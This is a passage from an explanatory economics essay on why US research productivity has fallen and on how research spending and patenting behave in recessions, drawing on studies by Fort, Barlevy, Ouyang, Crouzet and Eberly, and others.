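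The 49% is less certain than the direction of the change. Ekerdt and Wu assume that the spread of ability in the population is fixed, so when researchers' pay becomes more unequal, they infer that less able people have joined. But pay may also have become more unequal because US employers started to pay more for the same differences in skill, in which case 49% is too high. Workers in the model differ only in ability, so it also leaves out the talented women and Black Americans whom discrimination once kept out of research, and whose arrival should have raised researchers' average ability.

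### Have funding rules and institutions got worse?

Critics of research institutions think today's scientists could discover more if funders and universities let them. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new era of private science*, a few committees distribute a large share of US funding for basic research. Scientists who need the approval of established experts have a reason to propose work that those experts already believe in.

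The article cites a 2025 study in which Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt examined 100,000 grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They found that projects that departed from the consensus were less likely to have their funding renewed. For decades the NIH and other funders rejected proposals from Katalin Karikó, whose work underpins mRNA vaccines.

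Short-term pressure may also push scientists towards safe projects. In Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, a neuroscientist says that around 10% of grant applications succeed and cites a Pew survey in which 69% of scientists said that projects expected to yield quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) argue that rewarding scientists mainly for citations may also lead too many of them to crowd into established fields.

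Some of the best evidence that funding rules matter comes from a 2011 study by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. It compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for long periods and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. But the institute chooses its scientists carefully, so they may have been more promising in ways the comparison missed.

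The rules can explain a decline only if they have become worse. None of this shows that they have, and committees were already awarding grants in the 1960s.

One of two better-documented changes is the retreat of corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs, which invented the transistor. Hindustan Times links this retreat to how little of an invention's value goes to the firm that invents it. William Nordhaus estimated that share at 2.2% across the US economy. Instead of running their own laboratories, many companies now buy start-ups that grew out of university research.

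The other is ageing. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a study of 12.5 million scientists by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and co-authors, who found that scientists become less likely to produce disruptive work as they get older. In 1994 the United States stopped making academics retire at 70, while Britain kept compulsory retirement at 65 until 2011. American scholars then began to cite older papers relative to their British peers. So retirement rules probably affect which ideas academics use, but citing older papers is not the same as discovering less, and disruption scores have the faults described earlier.

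The maximum effect of administration is easier to estimate. In one survey, researchers said they spent about 44% of their time on administrative tasks such as writing proposals. Even if scientists in the 1960s had spent no time on such tasks, today's researchers would have lost less than half their working time. Most research takes place in companies, which do not depend on government grants. Research productivity also fell in chip companies and in German firms, where American grant committees have little influence.

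Myers and Tham note that economists have struggled to work out how much institutional frictions as a whole slow the production of knowledge. These frictions probably waste a good deal of talent, but there is little evidence that they explain most of the decline in research productivity.

Public research is still a good investment. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal research outside defence adds $2 to $5 in present value to GDP over the following three decades. Research productivity can fall while returns stay high, because the same percentage gain is worth more in a larger economy.

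### The loss may come after invention

The explanations so far all imply that each researcher produces fewer or less important ideas. Fort and colleagues tested this by separating two steps that most studies combine, from research to patents and from patents to growth. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers outside farming, from 1977 to 2021. These records show the familiar pattern. Research spending roughly tripled, but there was no lasting rise in the growth of sales per worker.

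#### From research to patents

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. They fell among listed companies, so studies limited to those companies could easily give the impression of a general decline. Listed companies' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share fell from over 70% to 30%, as firms in software, wholesale and professional services took a larger share.

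Fort and colleagues adjusted research spending for consumer prices, which have risen more slowly than skilled wages. Patents per effective researcher would therefore have risen even more than patents per research dollar. Citations and breakthroughs per research dollar also ended higher than they started, although breakthroughs peaked midway through the period.

Fort and colleagues also found that in the late 1970s, when the same firm spent 10% more on research, its patenting rose by about 2.5%. By the mid-2010s, it rose by about 4.6%. This doesn't prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents, since a firm with a promising project may raise both its budget and its patenting.

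Total patents grew much more slowly than firms' research spending alone would predict, and Fort and colleagues accept that this gives some support to the idea that patents are harder to get. But citations did not follow this pattern, and breakthroughs did so only in the later years. They ran 18 versions of this test, using different measures of research and patents, and found a clear long-run decline in two.

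#### From patents to growth

The link between patents and productivity did not weaken either. In 1977–82, when a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points.

The decline was in the growth that patents do not explain. After allowing for patents, size and age, firms' productivity growth rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its starting level. The table gives a similar breakdown for the total sales of patenting firms, where the unexplained part of growth did not weaken until after 2007.

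| Period | Sales growth over the period, % | Points predicted by patents | Points predicted by employment | Points from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

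(The 19 points for 1987–92 are partly an artefact, because the Census Bureau's data on finance begin in 1992. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Patents predict some growth in every period, and across all periods they account for just over a quarter of the total. The last column turns negative after 2007, although the financial crisis must be part of the reason.

But even the growth predicted from patents has fallen relative to research spending. Patents contributed an average of 2.5 points per period in the first decade and 2 points in the last, while research spending roughly tripled.

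Fort and colleagues offer several reasons why more research may yield less growth. Their growth estimates depend on the percentage growth in a firm's stock of patents, and a firm can patent more each year without raising that percentage, because its stock is also growing. Breakthroughs also arrive unpredictably, and when firms design products in the United States but make and sell them abroad, the resulting growth doesn't appear in US sales.

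Whether these findings contradict Charles Jones's model depends on how much each patent improves technology. If each patent improves it by a fixed percentage, a rise in patents per researcher means ideas have become easier to find. If each patent adds a fixed amount, the same rise is compatible with any β below 1, and research productivity in growth terms could still be falling.

#### Is a recent patent worth as much as one from 1980?

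An additional patent may do less for a firm's growth rate than it used to, because firms now hold more patents. The link between patents and productivity has grown stronger, but it concerns percentage growth in a firm's patent stock. Five new patents raise the stock of a firm with 50 patents by 10%, which in 1977–82 went with about 1.2 percentage points of extra growth. The same five raise the stock of a firm with 500 patents by only 1%, which went with less than 0.4 points even in 2012–17, when the link was stronger.

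Asterisk reports that, in a 2025 draft of Fort and colleagues' paper, the stock market value of the average patent had fallen over time. Inventions may have become worse, or they may be equally good but earn less. Software also became easier to patent in the 1990s, which would raise the number of patents even if inventiveness didn't change.

The count of breakthroughs can't show whether the average patent represents less innovation than it used to, because Fort and colleagues, like Kelly and colleagues, measure breakthroughs relative to each year's average. Kalyani's estimate that the average patent became 47% less original between 1981 and 2015 allows a rough adjustment. If patents per research dollar rose by half over about the same period, new technical terms per research dollar fell by about a fifth. The earlier calculation, which used the number of researchers instead of spending, gave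 a fall of almost half. Both are smaller than the fall in growth per research dollar, which was about two-thirds. The average patent probably does represent less innovation than it did in 1980, but not by enough to explain the whole fall in growth per research dollar.

#### Defensive research, weaker competition and slower diffusion

A firm may do research to keep competitors out. For example, it may build a patent thicket, a mass of overlapping patents that a rival would have to license or design around. *Patents to Products*, a study of consumer goods by David Argente and colleagues, found that market leaders relied on patents more than smaller firms did but introduced new products at a lower rate. After market leaders patented, their sales were higher than their new products could explain, and competitors introduced fewer new products.

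If a firm's patent mainly takes customers from rivals, the firm's sales gain still counts as growth predicted by patents. The rivals' losses end up in the residual, the part of growth that patents don't predict. So a steady link between patents and a firm's own sales does not show that the inventions are as useful to the economy as before.

Firms can also buy a competitor and shut down its research. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma called these deals killer acquisitions, and estimated that they made up 5% to 7% of the drug industry takeovers in their sample. That would be too few to affect national growth much, unless the threat of such deals also changes what other firms attempt.

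Weaker competition could slow growth even if firms keep inventing at the same rate. Average productivity rises when better firms take customers from worse ones. Work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, cited in Asterisk, found that this process has weakened in the United States. The typical firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but customers moved towards less productive firms. Fort and colleagues find that firms with more than 10,000 employees produced about 70% of breakthroughs in the 1970s, 59% in the 1990s and about 70% again by the 2010s. They suggest that the young innovators of the computer boom may have grown large and then stifled newcomers.

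Slower diffusion means that ideas take longer to spread from one firm to another. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates compared several possible causes of declining competition in the United States, including taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. They found that almost all of the decline came from lagging firms no longer catching up with leaders. They interpret this as slower diffusion of knowledge, but Asterisk points out that firms can fail to catch up for other reasons.

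Diffusion could matter a great deal. Nordhaus estimated that inventors keep only about 2% of the value of their inventions, so nearly all of the benefit would go to other people. Fort and colleagues link a firm's patents only to its own growth, so any gains that spread to all firms end up in the residual. They suggest that the residual may have declined partly because spillovers weakened. It could also have fallen because recent inventions are less useful to other firms, which is closer to the original claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

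Problems after invention can help explain slow growth since the mid-2000s. They explain the longer decline in research productivity less convincingly, because research productivity had been falling since the 1930s, while the residual rose until the early 1990s. Weak competition also can't easily explain why each doubling of chip density takes more research, since engineers measure density directly.

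### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several causes can operate at once, and their effects multiply. Suppose that graduate pay reflects none of the fall in researchers' ability, that larger teams produce no better work than small ones did, and that administration takes up 44% of the time scientists once spent on research. Together these would reduce output per measured researcher six- to sevenfold, most of the eightfold fall since the 1960s. The national totals alone therefore can't show that discoveries have become harder. But each assumption is close to the most extreme the evidence allows, and some of the effects overlap, so harder discoveries probably account for a good part of the decline.

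More specific observations would be better evidence.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is important |
|---|---|
| Easiest discoveries first | Equally able teams with unchanged funding take longer over each advance in an old field, and new fields start fast |
| Burden of knowledge | Output per person falls most in fields with the most to learn, and recovers where a new theory makes old knowledge unnecessary |
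| Less able recruits | The top few thousand researchers are as productive as their predecessors, and the decline stops where research stops taking a larger share of workers |
| Worse institutions | Similar scientists discover more when a lottery assigns them to funders with looser rules |
| Loss after invention | Leading firms keep improving as fast as before while the gap between them and other firms widens |

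Countries where the research share of the workforce has levelled off would be especially useful, because if research productivity there kept falling as fast as before, weaker recruits could not be the main cause. Comparing leading and lagging firms is harder, because a leading firm's measured productivity also rises when it gains the power to charge more. Data on physical output would avoid that problem.

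Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that adding researchers, human or AI, is the obvious remedy if the only problem is that each one achieves less. Extra researchers would help less if inventions already go unused.

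## What happens to research spending in a recession

The long-run puzzle is why so much more research yields no more growth, but the amount of research can also change over a business cycle. Companies do most research, and their sales and profits fall in a recession. An old argument in economics holds that they should do more research then, though one might expect them to cut it along with everything else.

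### The case for doing research in a slump

The argument goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist who published a study of business cycles in 1939. It relies on opportunity cost, which is what a firm gives up by using its staff one way rather than another. Suppose a carmaker's engineer adds $3,000 a week to sales by keeping the production line running. If the firm moves the engineer to designing a better gearbox, it loses those sales. In a slump the line stands half idle, and the same move costs only $1,000 a week. The gearbox will be useful for years either way, so the firm should schedule the design work for the slump.

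This works only if research draws on people who could otherwise help with production, and if researchers achieve as much in bad times as in good. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, defends both assumptions. About 40% of research wages go to support staff, whom a firm can reassign more easily than its chemists. Griliches found that a given research effort yields about as many patents in a recession as in a boom. The argument is weaker if research mostly uses purchased goods, since these don't become much cheaper just because the firm's own sales drop. Philippe Aghion and Gilles Saint-Paul showed in 1998 that, in that case, innovation would rise in booms.

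Studies that Barlevy cites find that firms concentrate some investments in productivity, such as retraining, reorganisation and machine upgrades, in periods of weak demand. Spending on formal research follows a different pattern.

### How closely research follows the economy

Barlevy compares US GDP growth from 1954 to 2002 with two measures of research in private industry, inflation-adjusted spending and the number of scientists and engineers. The headcount is a useful check because the price of research may not follow general inflation. Both measures grew faster when the economy did. At least one of them weakened in every recession except in the early 1980s, when research kept growing at its earlier pace.

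Since 1980, declines in research have lined up only loosely with recessions. In a longer working paper, *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models*, Barlevy (2004) notes that growth in research jobs fell during the 1991 recession, while growth in research spending fell only after it ended. Around 2001, the figures for research jobs weakened several years before spending fell sharply.

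In *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, a June 2026 draft, Crouzet and Eberly correlate US investment with output from 1950 to 2024, after removing the long-run trend from both. On quarterly data, the correlation with output is about 0.45 for research and 0.73 for equipment and structures. The gap is wider on annual data, where the correlations are 0.35 and 0.77. Most of the movement in research spending comes from individual firms changing their own budgets rather than from research shifting between firms.

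A correlation measures how reliably two series move together, not how far they move, so it might be the same whether research spending fell by 1% in every recession or by 20%. *On the Cyclicality of R&D* (Ouyang, 2009) estimates the size of the change using data from 20 US manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1998. When an industry's output rises by 10%, its research spending rises by about 1.4% in the same year and by 3% in total over two years. By Ouyang's comparison, the same-year link is a fifth as strong as the one Barlevy found in national data.

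Ouyang had suspected that national data might mislead because industries have their own cycles. The food industry's output, for instance, hardly tracks GDP. If an industry does its research when its own sales are low but the rest of the economy is booming, the national figures will show research rising in a boom. The industry data suggest that these differences in timing exaggerate how much research rises in booms but aren't the reason it rises.

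#### A falling amount and a rising share

Crouzet and Eberly also find that research held steady or rose as a share of output in most recessions since the Second World War, rising in those of 1982, 1990, 2008 and 2020. Research can still be procyclical, because its share also depends on how far output falls. According to Ouyang's figures, US output grew by an average of 3% a year between 1958 and 1998, and company-funded research grew by 5%. If output fell by 2% in a recession while research grew by 1%, research would rise as a share of output even though its growth had slowed.

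| | Year before | Recession year if both had stayed on trend | Actual recession year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,030 | 980 |
| Research | 20.0 | 21.0 | 20.2 |
| Research as a share of output | 2.00% | 2.04% | 2.06% |

Research ends up almost 4% below its trend, but its share of GDP rises because output is almost 5% below its own trend. The higher share doesn't make up for the lost research, because technology depends on how much research people do. The effect is small, though. In the idea production function with a λ of 1, a 4% shortfall in research would reduce a 1% growth rate of technology to 0.96% for that year.

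### Scarce credit

A firm pays its researchers now and earns from their work later, if at all. In a recession it has less profit to pay them with and more trouble borrowing, and a half-finished research project is worse collateral than a warehouse. So even firms that agree with Schumpeter might be unable to follow his advice.

Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012), in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, tested this on 13,000 French firms between 1994 and 2004. Firms with easy access to credit raised their research in downturns, as the opportunity-cost argument predicts, while firms short of credit cut it. Research in the constrained firms fell sharply in recessions and did not rise in proportion during upturns, so repeated cycles would leave them doing less research on average. The pattern appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few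 physical assets.

In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2008) stated the result for research as a share of each firm's total investment. That is a weaker claim because, as the table above illustrates, the share can rise even when a firm cuts its research spending, if it cuts its spending on machinery by a larger proportion.

Barlevy's American evidence points the other way. Barlevy looked at listed companies with at least $50 million in cash flow or $150 million in net worth, in 1996 dollars, which should have been able to pay for research easily. Their research growth fell in every recession, even in the early 1980s, and followed GDP more closely than that of listed companies as a whole. Such companies matter a great deal for the national total, because firms with at least 5,000 employees did 81% of the research that private industry both paid for and carried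 out between 1957 and 1998. Barlevy adds that firms still manage to pay for retraining and new machines in a slump.

Ouyang objects that nobody knows how rich a firm has to be before credit stops mattering to it. Ouyang's own test isolates the changes in an industry's output that come from shifts in demand. Research fell both when demand fell and when it rose. This fits a combination of the two theories, in which firms are too busy for research in a boom and too short of money in a slump. But in a simpler test that used all changes in output, research rose and fell with output, by about the same amount in each direction. The first result depends on how well the method isolates demand.

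Even a company with plenty of cash may hesitate to fund research if its shareholders have become more nervous. According to R&D Today, David Audretsch and four co-authors argue that downturns raise the return investors demand for holding shares, so research projects need a higher expected return to be funded. The effect is large for projects that pay off late. A payoff of $10 million in ten years is worth $4.6 million today if the firm requires 8% a year, and $3.9 million if it requires 10%.

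### Fear of imitation

Barlevy's own explanation is that inventors don't keep their profits for long. A patent has to describe the invention, so rivals can study it, improve on it and eventually replace it. This makes the first few years of sales especially valuable, so inventors would like them to fall in a boom.

Suppose an invention earns $10 million in a normal year but only $7 million in each of two recession years. Research is 10% cheaper then, so a budget that pays for nine inventions in a boom pays for ten in the recession. If the firm expects to keep the market for each invention for twenty years, ten made at the start of the recession earn $1.94 billion in total, while nine made after it ends earn $1.8 billion. If the firm expects rivals to take the market after three years, the ten earn only $240 million and the nine earn $270 million, so the firm does better to wait until the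 recession ends.

Firms could instead do the research in a recession and keep the results secret until the economy recovers. Andrei Shleifer argued in 1986 that firms would hold back inventions this way, and Patrick Francois and Huw Lloyd-Ellis later built a model in which firms also do the research during recessions. Barlevy replies that inventors tend to patent soon after a discovery, which suggests that they do not wait. In a later paper, Francois and Lloyd-Ellis argue that formal research can rise in booms even if firms do other innovative work in downturns, because formal research takes a long time to pay off and its uses are uncertain.

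In Barlevy's model, research peaks in booms only when firms face fixed costs as well as imitation. With imitation alone, research shifts towards booms but still peaks in slumps, because the lower cost of research in a slump has a larger effect. Adding fixed costs makes profits swing more than output, which is reasonable because profits do swing a lot in reality.

If Barlevy is right, the timing of research is wasteful for society, because firms move people into research when they are most needed in production. Barlevy suggests that governments might subsidise research during recessions, but warns that firms could take the money without making much effort. The published version, *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (Barlevy, 2007), concedes that other forces may make some procyclical research desirable, though probably not as much as occurs.

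#### Do fast-ageing products make the difference?

If imitation is the reason, research should follow the economy most closely in industries where new products quickly replace old ones. Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), in *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*, tested this on US companies and found this pattern. For several years their result was the best direct support for Barlevy's theory.

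Fabrizio and Tsolmon's finding that research spending rises and falls with an industry's output rested partly on a mistake in the data. Van Ophem, van Giersbergen and colleagues (2019), in *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited*, found that Fabrizio and Tsolmon had entered a zero wherever a company's research spending was missing. If a company reported nothing one year and $50 million the next, its spending appeared to have risen from zero. Zeros made up 38% of the 71,264 observations. After van Ophem and colleagues removed them, research spending was still procyclical, but in the full model a 1% rise in an industry's output was associated with only 0.09% more research spending, compared with 0.16% before.

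The difference between fast-ageing and slow-ageing products was no longer statistically significant in that model. Reliance on outside finance made research more procyclical in some, but not all, of the alternative versions. The correction therefore removes the main direct test of Barlevy's theory and gives modest support to the credit explanation.

### Uncertainty that only research can resolve

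Recessions also make the future harder to predict. Economists usually expect this uncertainty to reduce investment, because a firm that waits may learn something useful. For example, a manufacturer that isn't sure what steel will cost next year can postpone a new factory and learn the price just by waiting.

Crouzet and Eberly argue that research is different because a firm learns very little by waiting. A drug company can find out whether a drug works only by running trials. It can also stop if early results are bad, which makes uncertainty less of a deterrent.

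Suppose a firm's project will pay $100 million when complete. The first stage costs $10 million and the rest will certainly cost $90 million, so the firm breaks even. Now suppose the rest will cost either $50 million or $130 million, with equal odds, and only the first stage can reveal which. The average is still $90 million, but the firm can give up if the cost turns out to be $130 million, losing only the $10 million it has spent. If the cost is $50 million, it makes $40 million. On average it gains $15 million. If the two possible costs are $30 million and $150 million, the average gain rises to $25 million.

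Their model, which they adapt from one that Robert Pindyck published in 1993, works on the same principle, except that costs change continuously as the firm spends. In the simplest case, where all the uncertainty is of this kind and the firm doesn't discount the future, it starts a project if

expected cost < payoff × (1 + volatility² ÷ 2)

With no volatility, the firm will spend up to $100 million to earn $100 million. With a volatility of 0.4, it will start a project expected to cost up to $108 million, because it can stop if the work goes badly. Most real projects involve both kinds of uncertainty. In the model, a rise in uncertainty speeds up projects that are mostly research and delays those that are mostly construction.

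This could explain why firms protect research more than machinery, but the draft doesn't measure how much of the difference it explains. The model also treats the payoff as known, but in a recession a firm is often unsure how many customers it will have and can find out by waiting. In 2007, Nicholas Bloom offered a different explanation, that research spending is stable because research budgets are costly to adjust. When the outlook is unclear, firms put off both raising and cutting them, so research spending falls late. Spending fell late after the 1991 recession, which fits this account.

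### What German firms did in 2020

The studies so far infer firms' reasons from their budgets. Elfsbacka-Schmöller, Goldfayn-Frank and Schmidt (2024), in *Do Recessions Slow Technology Growth?*, asked the firms directly. They surveyed about 5,500 German firms through the country's central bank in the summer of 2021, asking how much each had planned at the end of 2019 to spend on research and on other innovation in 2020, and how much it had actually spent. Other innovation was mainly the adoption of technology that already exists elsewhere.

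| Firms that had planned such spending | Research | Adopting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Spent less than planned | 24.5% | 19.1% |
| Kept to the plan | 69.3% | 76.3% |
| Spent more than planned | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Average cut among firms that spent less | 65% | 69% |

(The abstract of the 2024 paper reverses the shares of firms that cut each kind of spending. The abstract of an earlier draft, Elfsbacka Schmöller, Goldfayn-Frank and Schmidt (2023), *The Cycle is the Trend*, has them the right way round.)

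The 65% cut applies only to the quarter of firms that cut research spending, and the figure gives small and large firms equal weight. Among these firms, the median reduction was €30,000 and the mean was €750,000. Across all firms with research plans, including those that met or exceeded them, spending was about 9% below plan.

Elfsbacka-Schmöller and colleagues also estimate that when a firm's output falls by 1%, it cuts research by 0.27% and technology adoption by about 0.3%. These estimates are rough because each uses only about 150 firms. Falling output also can't account for the whole shortfall, because at that rate the average firm's output would have had to fall by about a third to cut research by 9%.

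Of the firms that cut research, more than half cited uncertainty about the economy, more than half cited weaker demand, and more than half cited lockdowns and other pandemic work restrictions, which would not apply in an ordinary recession. No more than a fifth cited worse access to finance. Crouzet and Eberly's theory does not easily explain why so many firms gave uncertainty as a reason to cut, although the survey asked about the economic outlook and not about whether the research would succeed.

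Credit may still matter despite the low figure for finance, because the German government and the European Central Bank were providing plenty of support at the time. A third of the firms that kept to their plans said their situation had changed but they had enough money to carry on. Among firms that cut research, those with fewer than 30 employees cut it by 78% on average, compared with 52% for those with more than 125. The small firms may have made deeper cuts because they had less money in reserve, or because some had only one project to cancel.

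The survey has two other weaknesses. Firms had to recall in mid-2021 what they had planned before the pandemic. Half of them said they did at least occasional research, a far higher share than in another German survey, so some were probably counting activities that a statistician would not count as research.

#### Official figures for 2020 and after

National statistics also show that business research spending per head in Germany fell 6%, from €913 in 2019 to €854 in 2020, according to Elfsbacka-Schmöller and colleagues. It fell by 2% in the European Union as a whole, and it fell in Britain and Japan too. It did not fall in the United States, although it had in earlier recessions. Elfsbacka-Schmöller and colleagues attribute this to changes in US tax law, which gave companies a reason to do their research before 2022, because from then on they would have to spread the tax deduction over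 five years.

German companies did not make up for the cuts afterwards. Total business research spending was still below its 2019 level in 2021. In a follow-up survey, the same firms reported lower average research spending for both 2021 and 2022 than they had planned before the pandemic, and fewer than 5% said they were spending to catch up.

Investment in new technology dropped even more sharply. *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (Arntz, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) estimates that firms lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their pre-pandemic investment in frontier technologies, even though the pandemic gave them obvious reasons to experiment. Such cuts slow the spread of existing inventions, which can hold back productivity even if research continues as before.

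A long slump might damage research more than a deep but short one like that of 2020. In a model that Elfsbacka-Schmöller and colleagues built to accompany their survey, firms cut research more when demand falls moderately for a long time than when it plunges and recovers, because a new product earns money over several years. Similarly, Diego Comin and Mark Gertler found that US research is strongly procyclical over cycles lasting between 8 and 50 years. But over such long periods, low research spending could also cause slow growth.

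### Public research budgets

Governments could make up for the cuts by spending more on research themselves. Pellens, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Public R&D investment in economic crises*, examined whether they do in 29 rich countries between 1995 and 2019. Across good and bad years, government research spending grows about 0.4 percentage points faster when GDP growth is one point higher. The link with growth comes mostly from funding for universities and public laboratories, while government support for research in companies is roughly stable.

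In recessions, the average government neither cut nor raised its research spending. One reason is that public laboratories and universities can't easily dismiss their staff. In countries ranked in the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, however, each percentage point by which GDP shrank was associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth in public research spending. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, Germany considerably expanded its research programmes, especially for smaller firms, while Spain and Greece made severe cuts.

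Pellens and colleagues warn that this difference may widen the gap between strong and weak innovators. However, they used the 2020 ranking to classify countries over the previous 25 years. A country that protected its research budget throughout that period would probably rank higher by 2020, so differences in spending may also have affected the ranking.

Even in the leading countries, the extra public money is small compared with what companies spend. These governments spend about 0.74% of GDP on research on average. If GDP shrinks by 3%, the estimate implies that public research grows about 1.5 percentage points faster, which adds roughly 0.01% of GDP. Where business research is 2% of GDP, a fall of less than 1% in that spending would offset the increase.

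In 2020, combined public research spending rose significantly in the countries with data. Much of the money went into developing Covid vaccines, so the increase is weak evidence of what governments would do in an ordinary recession.

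## What happens to inventions in a recession

A recession usually pushes research spending below its trend, but inventions may not fall as much. Firms may drop their least promising projects, and some inventors have no research budget to cut. In the United States, the number of patent applications has hardly followed the business cycle since the Second World War. Recessions have a clearer effect on who invents and how ambitious the work is.

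### When does an invention happen?

A firm may do research, apply for a patent, receive the patent and start selling the product in different phases of the business cycle. *Innovation During Challenging Times* (Vukotić, Zubairy and Cascaldi-Garcia, 2025) puts the median delay between a US application and the grant at about three years, which is longer than any American recession since the 1930s. Microsoft, for example, applied for a patent on sending multimedia over computer networks in March 1997, during a boom, and received it in September 2001, during a recession. A count of patents by grant date would assign this invention to the recession.

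Grant dates also depend on how the patent office manages its queue. According to Griliches, from 1968 the US office issued a fixed number of patents each week and occasionally changed that number as its backlog varied. The number of grants could therefore hold steady through a recession regardless of how much people invented.

Filing dates are much better. Firms tend to apply early in a project, and Griliches reports that when a firm changes its research spending, its patent applications change mostly in the same year. But most R&D money goes on development, the work of turning an invention into a usable product, and much of that work comes after the application. If a firm drops a project at that stage because of a recession, the patent still counts as an invention.

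### Patents per unit of research

Griliches found that patent applications by US inventors from 1954 to 1987 rose when companies spent more on research and fell when the country spent more on defence, perhaps because defence drew effort away from patentable work. Adding economic growth, factory capacity use or share prices to the analysis explained almost nothing more. So a recession seems to affect patenting by changing how much research firms do, not by making researchers less inventive.

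The effect of research spending was also small. A 10% cut was associated with only 2% to 4% fewer patent applications. Taken literally, this means researchers produce more patents per dollar in a slump. Griliches was reluctant to read such estimates that way, because much of the yearly change in R&D budgets comes from development on existing projects, which yields few patents. For example, a firm that postpones testing a new engine spends less on R&D that year but doesn't invent any less.

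These estimates help explain why the national count is so steady. Ouyang estimates that when an industry's output falls by 10%, its research falls by 3% over two years. If patents respond to research as weakly as Griliches found, applications would drop by only about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Vukotić and colleagues find that between 1947 and 2019, after removing long-run trends, the correlation with GDP was 0.42 for research spending and −0.01 for patent applications.

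Vukotić and colleagues conclude that the outcome of innovation is largely independent of the business cycle. A patent count can't fully support that conclusion, since the number of patents could stay the same while their value fell. Much deeper slumps do show up in the count. Using data back to 1880, Griliches estimated that when the economy grows 10 percentage points more slowly one year, patent applications grow 3 points more slowly the next, and more slowly still if investment also drops. But his equation explained only 15% of the yearly variation in applications.

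### Inventing in a slump and launching in a boom

Even if inventors work at a steady pace, their products may reach the market in waves. Shleifer (1986), in *Implementation Cycles*, described an economy in which firms in different industries invent at different times but launch together. As in Barlevy's theory, each firm fears imitators, so it wants to make its first sales during a boom.

Suppose a shoe company finds a cheaper way to stitch shoes during a slump. If the company uses the method immediately, it will sell to customers who have little to spend, and rivals will copy the method before business recovers. If it waits until a dozen other industries launch their own inventions, the profits in those industries will help pay for its shoes. Other firms reason the same way, so the boom arrives when enough of them expect it. The economy could settle into a short cycle or a long one, depending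 on those expectations.

Governments can make people better off by smoothing out the business cycle. But if firms need a large boom to cover the fixed cost of launching an invention, a policy that prevents booms could stop technological progress altogether.

Francois and Lloyd-Ellis point out that the model produces booms and slowdowns but never a fall in output, and that it works only if nobody can store goods. Otherwise, firms might produce goods cheaply before the boom and sell them during it. In their own version, firms concentrate their innovative work just before a boom, which takes resources away from production and so helps cause the downturn.

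A firm can file for a patent early and still delay the launch until a boom, so Barlevy's objection that inventors patent too early to be waiting for one is not decisive. When Griliches was writing in 1990, a US patent became public only when it was granted, so a firm could apply during a slump and reveal nothing to its rivals until the economy had recovered.

Data on product launches would be a better test than patents. Moreira and Granja found that makers of consumer goods introduce fewer novel products in recessions. Shleifer predicted this timing, but Moreira and Granja attribute it to a shortage of finance. If they are right, the firms were unable to launch rather than waiting for a better time.

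### Was the Depression an inventive decade?

The largest test is the Great Depression. Patent applications fell sharply in the 1930s, yet the economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that no comparable period in US history was more technologically progressive. He claims that businesses put new methods to use unusually fast between 1929 and 1941, and that inventors restocked a "larder" of techniques that the economy drew on in the 1950s and 1960s.

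The claim about productivity depends on the choice of years. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, found that TFP grew more slowly in 1929–37 than in the 1920s. Field objects that this comparison understates TFP growth in the 1930s, because measured TFP falls when firms have idle capacity, and 1929 was a boom year while 14% of the workforce was unemployed in 1937. He therefore measures to 1941, when unemployment was down to about 10%. The country was already rearming by then, but it had spent only 2.5% of its military total for 1941–45, too little for wartime experience to have raised productivity much.

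In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2017), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer accept the choice of 1941 but recalculate the figures. They argue that Kendrick missed much of the improvement in workers' education, and so credited technology with some growth that came from better-educated workers.

| Period | TFP growth in the private economy, % a year (Field) | Same, adjusted for education (Bakker and colleagues) |
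|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 1.97 | – |
| 1929–41 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| 1941–48 | 1.51 | – |
| 1948–60 | – | 1.98 |
| 1960–73 | – | 2.21 |

On the adjusted figures, productivity grew fastest in the postwar decades rather than the 1930s. Field has not conceded, and estimates in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026) that productivity outside farming grew by almost 3% a year. Both sides' estimates show productivity growing quickly during the worst slump in modern American history. Even the lower estimate is well above the average of 1.3% a year that Bakker and colleagues find for 1899–1941.

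#### More researchers in the laboratories

Industrial research grew throughout the Depression. Manufacturers employed 6,274 people in research in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Companies founded an average of 73 laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936, up from 66 a year in the decade before. DuPont's chemists developed nylon and Teflon. Field remarks that chemists and engineers kept their jobs, unlike construction workers.

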